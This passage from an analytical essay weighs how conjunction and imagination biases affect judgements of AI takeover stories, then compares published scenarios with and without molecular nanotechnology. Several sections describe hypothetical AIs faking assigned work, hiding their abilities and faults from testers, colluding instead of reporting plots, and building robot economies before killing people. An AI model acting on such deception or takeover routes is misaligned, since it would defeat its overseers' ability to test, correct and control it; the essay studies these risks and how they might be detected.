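Their main explanation is that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and not at all like a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" fits her better than "bank teller". To check this, they had 88 other students rank the statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group, and 85 per cent put the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. The rankings by resemblance and by probability were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. When the researchers said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost nobody made the error.

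In the Poland study, the added detail, an invasion, would be a good reason for a diplomatic break. Tversky and Kahneman thought the strength of that link made the pair seem likely. Another version of the heart attack question supports this explanation. In it, 58 per cent of students thought it more probable that a certain man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the age given was that of an unrelated man, only 29 per cent made this error.

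Each step in Yudkowsky's story likewise gives a reason for the next, so a reader may well be judging how smoothly the story reads, which isn't evidence about whether a soft protein machine could build a hard one.

### What people mean by "probable"

The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer thought most of these people had made no error, because "probable" can also mean plausible or believable in ordinary speech, and a description of Linda would be pointless if the question were purely mathematical. For *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (1999), they asked 18 students in Munich to explain the word "probability" in the Linda problem to somebody who didn't know the word. Only 7 of the 39 explanations they gave were mathematical. When 20 other students explained "frequency" in a version of the problem that used that word, 54 of 55 explanations were mathematical.

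Changing the question changed the answers too:

| What students had to do | Broke the conjunction rule |
|---|---|
| Rank the statements about Linda by probability | 21 of 24 |
| Estimate the probabilities for Linda, picked by chance from 200 similar women | 16 of 24 |
| Estimate how many of 200 such women fit each statement | 3 of 23 |
| Estimate how many such women fit, with no total given | 4 of 25 |

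Tversky and Kahneman had also found that counting people reduces the error. They thought this was because a definite number of people makes it easier to see that one group is part of another. The last row of the table is evidence against this explanation, since the error stayed rare when students were given no number.

So someone who calls the nanotechnology story "likely" may only mean that it is coherent. This is a reasonable concern about casual speech, but it applies less well to the forecasters in Istanbul, who chose from a scale of percentages.

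Asking about numbers of people also helps much less when each participant sees only one of the statements. Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about why, so they designed experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports the results of asking separate groups how many of 100 women like Linda fitted a single description. The average answer was about 25 for "bank tellers" and about 40 for "bank tellers and feminists".

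Hertwig suspected that some people read "and" as in "we invited friends and colleagues", which includes people who are only one or the other. He proposed the wording "bank tellers and are feminists" instead. With this wording, the effect remained in the first experiment, disappeared in a second that had no other items to judge, and returned in a third that had several. The results did not lead either man to change his theory.

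*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with a larger sample of 1,032 people recruited online, and left out the other items. On average, participants thought that 10 of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, 19 were "bank tellers and feminists" and 20 were "bank tellers and are feminists". The effect was clear, and Hertwig's wording made no difference. But there was no effect for James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family. Participants guessed that 18 of 100 men like him were Republicans and 15 were "Republicans and artists". The error is therefore real, but it depends heavily on the example, so the result for Linda does not show how large the error would be for a story about AI.

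Like these separate groups, most readers of a takeover story see one detailed version. They have no shorter version to compare it with, which would remind them that each added detail makes the whole story less likely.

### Random noise

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts explain the same results without resemblance. In their model, people estimate a probability in a sensible way, by recalling cases and counting how many fit, but they sometimes misread a case. If they misread each one with probability d, their average estimate of an event with true probability P is

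(1 − 2d)P + d

Suppose that 2 of 100 remembered cases fit and that people misread 5 per cent of the cases at random. On average, they will miss 0.1 of the 2 and wrongly count 4.9 of the other 98, so their average estimate will be 6.8 per cent. Noise raises estimates of low probabilities because far more cases can be wrongly counted than missed.

In *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, Costello and Watts (2016) add that judging whether a case is "A and B" takes two decisions, so people should misread it more often than a single feature. Their model best fitted data from an experiment with coloured shapes when noise was set at 5 per cent for single features and 9 per cent for combinations. At those rates, people would give an average estimate of 9.8 per cent for a story with a true probability of 1 per cent, but only 6.8 per cent for the outcome it leads to, which has a true probability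 of 2 per cent.

They also cite evidence against resemblance as the explanation. In a 1991 experiment, Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen asked participants about the eyes and hair of aliens on imaginary planets, for whom nobody has a stereotype. Participants made the error as often as they did for people like Linda.

When Costello and Watts simulated 29 combinations from an earlier study, the simulated error rates differed from the real ones by about four percentage points on average. This is a good fit, but they had let the program search for a suitable true probability for each combination. The model also underestimated the error rate where the error was most common, producing 66 per cent compared with 84 per cent in the earlier study.

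The model predicts the most error when people judge long stories about unlikely events, such as detailed AI takeover stories. But it assumes that people count remembered cases, and nobody remembers an AI takeover. The forecasters in Istanbul typically gave answers far below 5 per cent, so the noise in their answers must have been much lower than in the experiment with shapes.

### When a detail is news

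In *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) defend the people who choose the longer statement. They argue that in everyday life people expect to learn from what they hear. Being told that Linda is a bank teller would make you revise your picture of her more than being told that she is a feminist bank teller. They propose measuring how likely something is by how little it would surprise you, and prove that this measure doesn't obey the conjunction rule.

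In one of their experiments, 64 per cent of students chose the longer statement about Linda. The share was 39 per cent when the researchers presented her as a record that a computer filter had picked by chance from a database, so that there was no hidden person to learn about. In another experiment, students could bet that the second roll of a die would be red, or that the first would be green and the second red. At first 61 per cent chose the bet on both rolls, which was less likely to win, but after 30 rounds only 29 per cent did.

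This may explain why people answer as they do, but it doesn't make their answers good estimates of probability. Maguire and colleagues accept that a bet on a combination of events never pays out as often as a bet on one of them. Anyone deciding how much to worry about AI needs to know how likely a scenario is.

Nick Tarleton's point, that a story can alert people to a route they had missed, is a better defence, and one of Tversky and Kahneman's own experiments supports it. They described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank what the police might find by how likely it was. Only 23 per cent ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict. This rose to 50 per cent when the statement added that he had done it to stop the employee talking to the police. In similar problems, adding a motive tended to have this effect when the motive was reasonable,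 fairly likely and not one that people would think of unprompted.

So the motive may have given students an idea that the other group lacked. If it was a good idea, the other group was wrong to judge a murder unlikely merely because they couldn't think of a reason for it. The same could be true of the forecasters who didn't read about Poland. The two groups' answers still can't both be right, but the group given more detail isn't necessarily the one that was wrong.

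This matters for takeover stories, since many people doubt the danger because they can't see how a computer program could hurt anyone. Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI takeover at 1 per cent for that reason, then hears a route that she thinks has a 3 per cent chance. She should now put takeover by any means at at least 3 per cent. If a chemist later convinces her that the machines it relies on can't work, she should subtract that 3 per cent. Her estimate for all other routes remains, and it needn't be exactly 1 per cent, since she now knows that she can overlook a route that seems plausible to her.

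But she has to be right that the route deserves 3 per cent, and how easily people can imagine something is a poor guide to how likely it is. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing". The median estimate was 13.4. Other students estimated how many would have "n" as their second-last letter, and their median was only 4.7, even though every word ending in "ing" fits that description too. The first estimate was higher because words ending in "ing" come to mind more easily.

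### Possibilities nobody mentions

The word experiment also shows the opposite danger. The students who thought of few words gave too low a figure, and people can likewise underestimate an outcome that could happen in many ways they don't think of.

Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1973 study by Maya Bar-Hillel, among others, as evidence that people overestimate the chance of several things all happening. They also warn that people who judge probability by imagining stories favour an outcome that needs a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. For example, seven steps with a 90 per cent chance each will all succeed 48 per cent of the time. At least one of seven independent events with a 10 per cent chance each will happen 52 per cent of the time, though the first outcome may seem more likely.

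This bias can make an AI takeover seem either more or less likely than it is. A reader may overestimate the chance that an AI's plan will succeed, which requires every step to work, and underestimate the chance that some small problem will spoil it. The same reader may underestimate the overall chance of takeover when there are a dozen possible routes that each look unlikely.

Bar-Hillel's result is compatible with Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy because the two concern different ways of estimating the probability of a chain of events. People who judge the chain as a whole tend to give too high a figure, whereas estimating each stage and multiplying can give one that is too low.

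The best-developed theory of neglected possibilities is support theory, which Tversky and Koehler (1994) set out in *Support Theory*. In this theory, people attach probability to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, s, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

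People usually judge an event to be more likely when its description is split into parts. For example, they give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two mean the same thing. The longer version reminds them of causes they might have overlooked.

Some invented numbers show how this could affect estimates of AI risk. Suppose a reader gives "AI takes over" a support of 2 and "AI doesn't take over" a support of 8, so she judges the risk to be 20 per cent. If somebody lists hacking, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and "some other way" as routes to a takeover, its support might rise to 4 and the judged risk to 33 per cent. If somebody else then lists all the ways people might prevent a takeover, and this doubles the support for "AI doesn't take over" to 16, the judged risk returns to 20 per cent.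 A speaker can therefore raise or lower an audience's estimate by choosing which outcome to describe in detail.

Listing more possibilities doesn't always make people's estimates more accurate. People might take an item's presence on a list as a hint that it is likely. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The digit couldn't be a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 per cent. People had overestimated the separate possibilities, as they might with a list of takeover routes.

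Support theory also suggests that if a critic refutes the nanotechnology story, readers will tend to give little weight to Yudkowsky's fallback, a method no human has thought of, because it is an unlisted possibility. They may be wrong to do so, but the theory doesn't show how to work out how much weight the fallback deserves.

### From the laboratory to experts on AI

These errors aren't confined to students, since the doctors and forecasters made them too. But Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and warned that their results don't show how common such errors are elsewhere. The forecasters in Istanbul also judged only a single sentence, whereas people who work on AI risk have often argued about these stories for years and heard many versions.

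Tversky and Kahneman thought that breaking a judgement into parts and calculating gives some protection, and Carlsmith tries to do this with his six premises. The protection is only partial, because each of the six figures is still an intuitive judgement. The students with the die improved with practice over 30 rounds, but they saw immediately whether they had won each round, and nobody can get that kind of feedback about the end of human control.

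None of these experiments used a story about AI, although the design of the Poland study would be easy to adapt. Two groups could estimate the chance of an AI takeover, with one reading the nanotechnology story first. Higher estimates from that group would show that the story changes minds, but not whether readers had learned about a real danger or had merely found a takeover easier to picture.

Tversky and Kahneman wrote that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but are a misleading way to judge how probable it is. Yudkowsky's "lower-bound model" is meant to establish feasibility, so they would have accepted this use of a scenario, provided that the chemistry works.

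## Takeover stories compared, with and without nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's story is one of several published accounts of how an AI could defeat humanity, and most of the others don't depend on molecular nanotechnology. The stories differ in how long the takeover lasts, how much warning people get, and whether the AI still needs human workers afterwards. Including nanotechnology changes these details much more than it changes the outcome.

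### Overwhelming weapons or overwhelming numbers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) lists the abilities Bostrom gives his AI. The AI can improve itself, hack into computers across the world, manipulate people, get rich quickly, plan better than any human, and invent cheap weapons that can overpower armies.

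In his book, Bostrom uses molecular machines as an example of the weapons an AI could use to take over, and he chose them because they are fast. He also says an AI might win by hijacking politics or hacking into existing weapons, but he thinks these routes might be needlessly slow because they would work at the speed of human minds and bodies.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote for readers who doubt that a superintelligence is possible. His AI can do only what a skilled person could do from a computer at home, but there are a great many copies of it. He assumes that training the first one takes 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations and that running a copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The computers that trained it could then supply

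10<sup>30</sup> / 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds ≈ 300 million years

of work, or about 300 million copies running for a year. That is some 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers.

The AIs would still need somewhere to run without being switched off. Karnofsky suggests that human allies could rent property for them, or that the AIs could stay on a company's servers and fake the work they were supposed to be doing. From there they could recruit more people, make money, and build or take over weapons.

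Karnofsky mentions nanotechnology only in a footnote that refers readers to another website, and his argument would not change if nanotechnology were impossible. It depends on the AI copies working together, which he assumes for the sake of argument. Three hundred million AIs would be much less dangerous if they reported one another's plots. He also expects people to do much of the physical work at first, either as the AIs' allies or by building robots for ordinary commercial reasons.

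### Sable and its online supplement

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A reader replying to the LessWrong post *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* was pleased that Yudkowsky had dropped "exotic nanotech" as a main threat. The book's story does drop it, but Yudkowsky still expects it to be a main threat.

The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about a fictional AI, Sable, and Galvanic, the company that builds it. According to The Spectator's review, *The end is nigh*, Sable kills off humanity with a cancer engineered in a laboratory. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a 40-minute video version, quotes a passage in which Sable builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine. The resulting pandemic comes in several waves.

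Yudkowsky and Soares confirm in the book's online supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, that they deliberately left molecular manufacturing out of the takeover story. They write that humanity would lose even if no such "win immediately" technology existed, and that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical" to the book's argument.

They still guess that the most likely result of building a superintelligence is that it invents something at least as powerful as nanotechnology, "and then humanity just loses". They describe machines like those Drexler proposed, which live on sunlight and air and double in number every hour. They cite Freitas's calculation that such machines could black out the sky in less than three days. In this scenario, an AI with a lead of only a few months could destroy every rival, human or artificial.

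They admit that a machine can be physically possible and still be too hard for the first superhuman AIs to build. They expect otherwise because they see the problem as mostly one of thinking, with a fairly short period of testing. titotal disputed that view, and leaving nanotechnology out of the story does not settle the disagreement.

The video changes the plot further. In the book, Sable is one mind spread over 200,000 chips, and it thinks in long strings of numbers that people can't read. In the video, it is many separate copies that reason in words, like existing language models. The video's makers wanted to show that a disaster wouldn't necessarily require a major change in how AI works. They kept the ending, but writers can do that whatever else they change, so the video is evidence of which details its makers consider inessential, not of what would really happen.

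### Waiting for the robots

AI 2027 is a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in 2025. In the worse of its two endings, a misaligned AI called Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in late 2027, but people might still manage to pull the plug. It therefore waits:

1. In late 2027 it wins the trust of the US government by being useful, and trades favours like any lobbyist.
2. In 2028 it manages special economic zones, where people build factories on its instructions, which reach them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.
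3. In 2029 it makes a secret bargain with its Chinese rival. The two present this to their governments as a peace treaty, and a joint successor replaces them both.
4. In mid-2030, when robots can run everything, the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the killing takes hours and follows more than two years of preparation. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, the post announcing the scenario, a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030 because by then it would have automated enough of the economy to survive without them. This ending does not involve molecular nanotechnology.

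Kokotajlo and his co-authors do suggest something similar in a side note on how fast a robot economy might eventually grow. Their example is a new kind of indigestible algae that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. The arithmetic is sound, since a single cell a micron across would need about 88 doublings, or 44 days, to cover the sea. But bhauth's objection that natural algae often run short of iron would apply to these algae too, unless they were designed to need much less of it. The takeover doesn't depend on the algae.

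### A sudden arrival in an ordinary world

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects events to move much faster. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that today's language models won't lead to superintelligence, but that a new kind of AI, closer to the human brain, will. Language models learn mainly by imitating human writing, so in his view they run out of material to learn from near the level of existing human knowledge. The new kind would work things out for itself, so it could keep improving past the human level.

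Byrnes thinks the kind of AI he describes would need few chips and would go from looking irrelevant to being superintelligent within two years, possibly within a single training run. He compares the result to a million sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann who can read one another's minds. In the scenario he considers most likely, the AI escapes onto the internet in a world much like today's.

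Byrnes mentions nanotechnology only in passing, as one of the things such an AI might make. But his AI arrives before anyone has built a robot economy, so if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to run the power stations or make new chips. Agent-5 has solved this problem by 2030. Byrnes answers that an AI like his could survive without people almost from the start.

In one thought experiment in defence of this view, everyone on Earth drops dead, leaving only a very clever AI on a chip powered by a solar panel, and two robots that it can control remotely. The electricity grid fails within days or weeks, but the solar panel keeps working for decades. The robots collect more panels and chips from abandoned buildings, each chip runs another copy of the AI, and the copies build more robots from scrap. They might need a very long time to make their own chips, but they would be under no pressure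 from humans to do it quickly.

This is a good argument that an AI could survive without the whole of modern industry. But the robots must already be able to repair each other and rewire a solar panel, and the AI must be able to run on a few scavenged chips. It would also lose nearly all its computing power for years, since the large data centres would shut down when the grid failed. An AI that expected to be shut down the next day might accept that loss, but one that people trusted would do much better to wait.

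### Speed, surprise and independence

In *AGI Ruin*, nanotechnology gives the AI speed, surprise and independence from human industry. Each of the usual substitutes lacks at least one of these.

| Route | How long it might take | Would people notice? | Could the AI then do without people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology, as in *AGI Ruin* | Days | Not until too late | Yes |
| Hacking | Hours to weeks | Perhaps not at first | No |
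| A pandemic | Weeks to months | Not at first | No |
| Persuasion and politics | Months to years | They would see it, but might not recognise the danger | No, but people would keep working for it |
| Self-copying robot factories | Years | Yes | Yes |

A pandemic could kill people quickly, but an AI would still need robots for work such as mending power lines, and robots are hard to hide. *AI 2027* therefore combines several routes. Its AI, Agent-5, uses politics to get factories built, the factories to replace human workers, and disease only at the end. The combination is believable as a plan, but it takes much longer than the week Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, and people can watch most of it happening.

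A slower takeover would give people more chances to respond. If an AI could go from a computer to control of the world in a week, every safeguard would have to be in place before anyone switched it on. If it first needed years to build factories, governments could change the law in the meantime, companies could replace the AI with a better one, and investigators could ask why the factories were being built. But they might not do any of this. In AI 2027, people come to trust the AI more during the years of waiting, because it behaves perfectly and the predicted disasters don't come.

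An AI without nanotechnology might also have no reason to kill anyone. If it depends on power stations and chip factories, it has to keep people working in them by paying, deceiving or ruling them. Karnofsky counts that as defeat, which he defines as a situation where people could be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. Removing nanotechnology therefore weakens the claim that everyone dies at the same moment much more than the claim that people lose control.

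### Whether substitutes do the same work

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* is the most direct attempt to show that the feasibility of Drexler's machines hardly matters. Its author, who admits to knowing little physics, makes the case in stages, giving up more ground at each one:

1. Drexler's own designs may fail, but there are so many other possible designs that ruling them all out would mean showing that life is already close to the best possible machine.
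2. Suppose life is the best possible at the molecular scale. Cells still build large, clever animals, including people who make power stations. A gram of DNA can store about 215 petabytes, enough for a great many blueprints, so an AI could design a species that builds nuclear plants and chip factories by instinct.
3. Suppose nobody can engineer life either. Robotic factories that make copies of themselves are obviously possible, and they alone would be enough to replace human industry.

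The second stage proves less than it seems to, because DNA's storage capacity has no bearing on the hard part, which is growing an animal that can carry out the plans for a chip factory. Storing the plans is easy, and a few hard drives can do it.

The third stage is much stronger, because it needs no new physics or chemistry. For the speed, the author cites an estimate by Carl Feynman that such factories could double in number about every five weeks. The published estimates for self-copying systems differ enormously:

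| What is copying itself | Doubling time | Time to grow about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular machines, in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Robots made of living tissue that grow like small animals | 1 to 3 days | 10 to 30 days |
| Robotic factories, in Feynman's estimate | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| The AI-run zones in AI 2027, if they traded with nobody | 1 year | 10 years |
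| A machine shop making its own tools, without electronics | 5 years | 50 years |
| The present world economy | 20 years | 200 years |

The third column assumes that the doubling time stays the same, whereas Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect it to shrink as the robots improve. The factories would also start much larger than a molecular machine, so they would need far fewer doublings to matter. Even so, ten hours would give people no warning, while a year would give them plenty. The author replies that an AI could build the first factories in secret, which would shorten the warning but limit how many it could build.

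One reader accepted that self-copying factories are possible but asked how anyone would get to them, using a machine shop as an example. A machine shop can already make most of the parts for another, but in practice it buys its screws, bearings and electronics because the world economy makes them far faster than one shop could. The reader therefore expected a long intermediate stage in which factories copied most of themselves but bought the remaining parts. People could stop the factories at that stage by refusing to sell to them.

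Another reader proposed robots made of living tissue. Fruit flies turn air and simple food into more fruit flies in a few days, and such creatures wouldn't need to think if an AI steered them by remote control. A critic answered that flies don't do anything an AI needs. To be useful, millions of them would have to join into something larger without overheating, or each would need abilities that no insect has ever had. Remote control wouldn't solve the heat problem or make a fly strong enough to lift a girder.

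The reader who proposed the living robots also gave two reasons why none of this might happen soon. The first superintelligence would have to run on existing chips, and it might not be clever enough to design such things until somebody had spent years making more chips. It might also see a more powerful AI as a threat and use its influence to slow AI development.

The reader who had praised Yudkowsky for dropping nanotechnology thought that robotic factories would work but that almost everyone would notice the robot security guards and draw the right conclusion. An AI that needed the factories would therefore be charming and obedient until the factories could run without people, and its makers would believe they had aligned it on the first attempt. If the AI was only slightly smarter than humans, people might get "two or three shots" at correcting it, but they would have to agree to take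 them while it was advising their leaders.

The post's title is right about the possible outcome. An AI that controls self-copying factories can eventually do without people, whether or not Drexler's molecular machines can be built. But the factories don't provide the speed or secrecy of nanotechnology, and the fastest takeover stories depend on both.

### Too little detail, or too much story

Critics have also attacked these stories as a group, though their demands conflict. One critic of accounts by Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and others complained that such writers skip every practical difficulty. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production, and even a very intelligent designer would have needed workshops, materials and tests. An AI learned the game of Go in a day by playing against itself, but scientific research can't be done that way. The critic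 also doubted that an AI could win followers by text or video, since political leaders have relied heavily on personal presence, and pointed out that a government could freeze the AI's money.

These complaints are reasonable against a nanofactory built in a week, but weaker against AI 2027, where people willingly build the factories over several years. AI 2027 also says it doesn't assume an AI could talk anyone into anything, and that its plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5's money would be hard to freeze too, because the government is on its side.

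In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer too much story and no evidence, and they focus on the claims about an AI's goals. The three co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, and say critics accuse their work of endangering the world, so they have an interest in the answer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter on why AIs would want the wrong things, they found a fictional conversation between two aliens, several scenes about an imaginary AI called Mink, and almost no research. They argue that nobody can test a theory that makes predictions about future superintelligences but not about existing systems.

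Readers answered that some arguments have to rely on logic. If people can work out today how a very capable AI could deceive its trainers, they shouldn't have to wait for one to do it. This is partly right, since logic can show that an AI with certain goals would have reason to deceive people. But whether training produces those goals is an empirical question that experiments on existing systems can help answer.

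Barnett and colleagues also reject the claim that people will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe. They expect a long middle period in which AIs, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but unable to conquer the world. The AIs' faults would show up during this period, while people could still fix them.

The length of the middle period depends partly on nanotechnology. If an AI could build Drexler's machines in a week, it could go from harmless to unbeatable almost at once, with no middle period. If it needed a robot economy, the period would last years, but people could learn from those years only if the AI's faults showed. Agent-5 hides its faults the whole time, so people who tested it would conclude that their methods worked.

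Adding more detail to a takeover story wouldn't satisfy either kind of critic. Explaining every step would answer some of the practical questions, but each added step could also fail, and Barnett and colleagues would have more fiction to object to. Some details also shouldn't be published, because a convincing account of how to make a weapon would teach readers how to make it. This justifies keeping some steps vague, but vagueness also makes a weak step harder to spot.

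Engineering studies would be more useful than longer stories. Denain and Ho argue in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that researchers have thought carefully about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are. They want engineers to work out a detailed route to nanotechnology and then ask how much sooner a large number of AIs with human abilities could complete it, first at human speed and then at a hundred times that speed. They could name only one public study of this type, by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robots and found that it could double in size within weeks.

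Denain and Ho suggest imagining a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts. If a study showed that these AIs could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then cleverer AIs could too. If it showed that they probably couldn't, anyone who still believed in the week-long version would have to say which extra ability makes the difference. Such a study would largely satisfy the critic who wants practical detail. Barnett and colleagues would still ask for evidence about the AIs' goals, which no study of solar panels or molecular gears can provide.

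### What would count against each story

Byrnes's story is among the easiest to test because he gives a time limit. If a new, brain-like kind of AI appeared and spent five years doing useful work without passing human experts, he would be wrong about the sudden jump. He would also be wrong if language models themselves became superintelligent.

If the dates in AI 2027 turn out to be wrong, that would count only against its timetable. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the explosion in AI capabilities had slipped from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario came out. The scenario's central claim is that an AI could get people to build an economy that no longer needs them, without those people seeing the danger. That claim would look much weaker if robot factories still needed human repairs and supplies for many years after superhuman AIs began managing them, or if monitoring caught AIs trying to sabotage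 their successors and companies acted on it.

Karnofsky's argument would be weaker if a human-level AI needed so much computing power that its makers could run only thousands of copies. He also assumes that the AIs would coordinate, which researchers can test by giving many AIs the chance to plot together and counting how many join in and how many report it. Good behaviour would be reassuring only if the AIs didn't realise they were being tested.

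The crucial evidence about the nanotechnology story in *AGI Ruin* would be how long AI takes to get from designed proteins to machines made of stiff materials. If superhuman AIs with well-equipped laboratories had not managed this after ten years, the week-long timetable would be refuted and the "lower bound" would be seriously in doubt. That evidence would come very late, so an engineering study done beforehand would be useful.

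Sable is the hardest case to test because it conceals what it can do. In the passages that AI in Context quotes, it could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, but holds back to avoid attention. Developers therefore couldn't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI that looks limited and friendly really is, or is hiding its abilities as Sable does. They would need some other way to check, for example by reading its internal reasoning or by training a copy to show everything it can do. If such methods reliably exposed hidden abilities that researchers had planted, and then found none in the most advanced systems, that would be evidence against the story.

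## Whether science-fictional framing makes people dismiss the risk

People often object to the nanotechnology story because it sounds like science fiction. Critics who say this usually mean that the story is unlikely to be true, while people who share Yudkowsky's fears usually mean that it will put audiences off even if it is true. These are separate claims, so evidence for one has little bearing on the other.

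### Whether sounding absurd counts against a prediction

Yudkowsky uses the name "absurdity heuristic" for the rule of thumb that a claim which sounds absurd is probably false. He accepts that the rule often works, but lists three situations in which it misleads people:

- They know a law that overrides appearances. Most things fall when you let go of them, but a calculation shows that a helium balloon will rise.
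- They have other indirect evidence, such as a large study, that contradicts common sense.
- Conditions change so much that familiar patterns stop holding, which he thinks is normal over fifty years.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, who was accused of fraud in 1913 after promising to send the human voice across the Atlantic. Yudkowsky concluded that over the past few centuries, people who cried "Absurd!" would have done better to say "I don't know".

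Readers replied that he had looked only at predictions that sounded absurd and came true. A short calculation shows how often the mockers would have to be wrong for his conclusion to hold. A common way to score a forecast is to charge the forecaster −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, where p is the probability they gave to what actually happened. Saying "I don't know" to a yes-or-no question means giving each answer 50 per cent, which always costs 1 bit. Someone who gives an absurd-sounding prediction 1 per cent pays only 0.0145 bits if it fails, but 6.64 bits if it comes true. If a share f of such predictions come true, the average cost is

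6.64f + 0.0145(1 − f)

A mocker who gives absurd-sounding predictions a 1 per cent chance has an average penalty of more than 1 bit only if more than about 15 per cent of them come true. Yudkowsky gave no count of the predictions that failed, so his examples can't show whether the share was that high. But the scoring formula does support a weaker version of his point. If one prediction in ten comes true, the mocker's average penalty is 0.68 bits, while a more careful person who says 10 per cent has an average penalty of 0.47.

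Past forecasts of molecular nanotechnology are a better guide here than de Forest's radio. Advocates have already missed several of their own dates, which is a good reason to distrust confident timetables but weaker evidence about whether anyone will ever build the machines. The exception for helium balloons doesn't support the story either, because anyone can reliably calculate what a balloon will do, whereas the National Research Council concluded that nobody could do the same for Drexler's machines.

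A reader who finds assemblers absurd has a fair reason to start with a low probability, but not to stop considering the question. Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* gives the example of a man who hears about evolution, thinks monkeys can't turn into humans, and refuses to consider it further.

Resemblance to a particular film is even weaker evidence. Yudkowsky writes in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He thinks such stories are a bad place to start because writers choose what is exciting, and a film in which humanity suddenly died out without a fight would be no fun to watch. A story also has to follow a single path, which he illustrates with a scene in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent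 probability and an iron crowbar with 20 per cent. Anyone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has picked one very specific possibility from an enormous number without evidence.

By this argument, *The Terminator* is not evidence for or against the claim that machines will attack people. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story also describes only one possible course of events, so by his own reasoning its vividness shouldn't persuade anyone.

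West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026), a blog post, argues that people fear AI because of science fiction. It traces the fear to an idea at least as old as a 1965 story by Arthur C. Clarke, that a superintelligence with a survival instinct will emerge by itself from any system that is complex enough. If people feared AI only because of such stories, their fear would be poor evidence of danger. But Drexler's case for assemblers rests on calculations, and the case for AI risk rests largely on arguments about what a capable system would have reason to do, so a critic still has to show where those calculations and arguments are wrong.

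### The study that vanished from a 2003 bill

Drexler's proposal lost a political fight over its resemblance to science fiction long before anyone wrote about diamondoid bacteria. In 2003 Congress passed a law that increased federal spending on nanotechnology. An earlier version of the bill called for a study of the technical merits of "molecular manufacturing", with a timeline and a research agenda if possible. According to The New Atlantis, someone changed this at a very late stage to a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. As a result, the instructions to the National Research Council fitted Drexler's machines poorly.

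Drexler's supporters blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance, a group representing mainstream nanotechnology companies. Its president, Mark Modzelewski, ridiculed the idea of a "devious cabal", but another Alliance official had already admitted to a reporter that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the study. In comments to US News that the Foresight Institute reposted, Modzelewski said that neither legitimate scientists nor, in the end, Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

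The companies sold products such as sunscreen and stain-resistant trousers, but the public was hearing about "grey goo", and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) featured a murderous swarm of tiny machines. Environmental activists and Prince Charles had begun to worry, and some critics wanted to halt all nanotechnology research. So the Alliance may have wanted the study dropped because frightening stories were bad for business, and "sci-fi" may have been only a convenient insult. Smalley's scientific objections also gave legislators a more respectable reason to drop the study.

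Drexler's vision of self-replicating machines had helped to win the field's funding. Michael Burgess, a Republican congressman, told the House that the world was moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". The New Atlantis, which was sympathetic to Drexler, argued that politicians would never have planned to spend $1 billion a year on better trousers. If that is right, the science-fictional idea that attracted funding for the whole field later kept its author from getting a hearing.

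### Reactions to the AI stories

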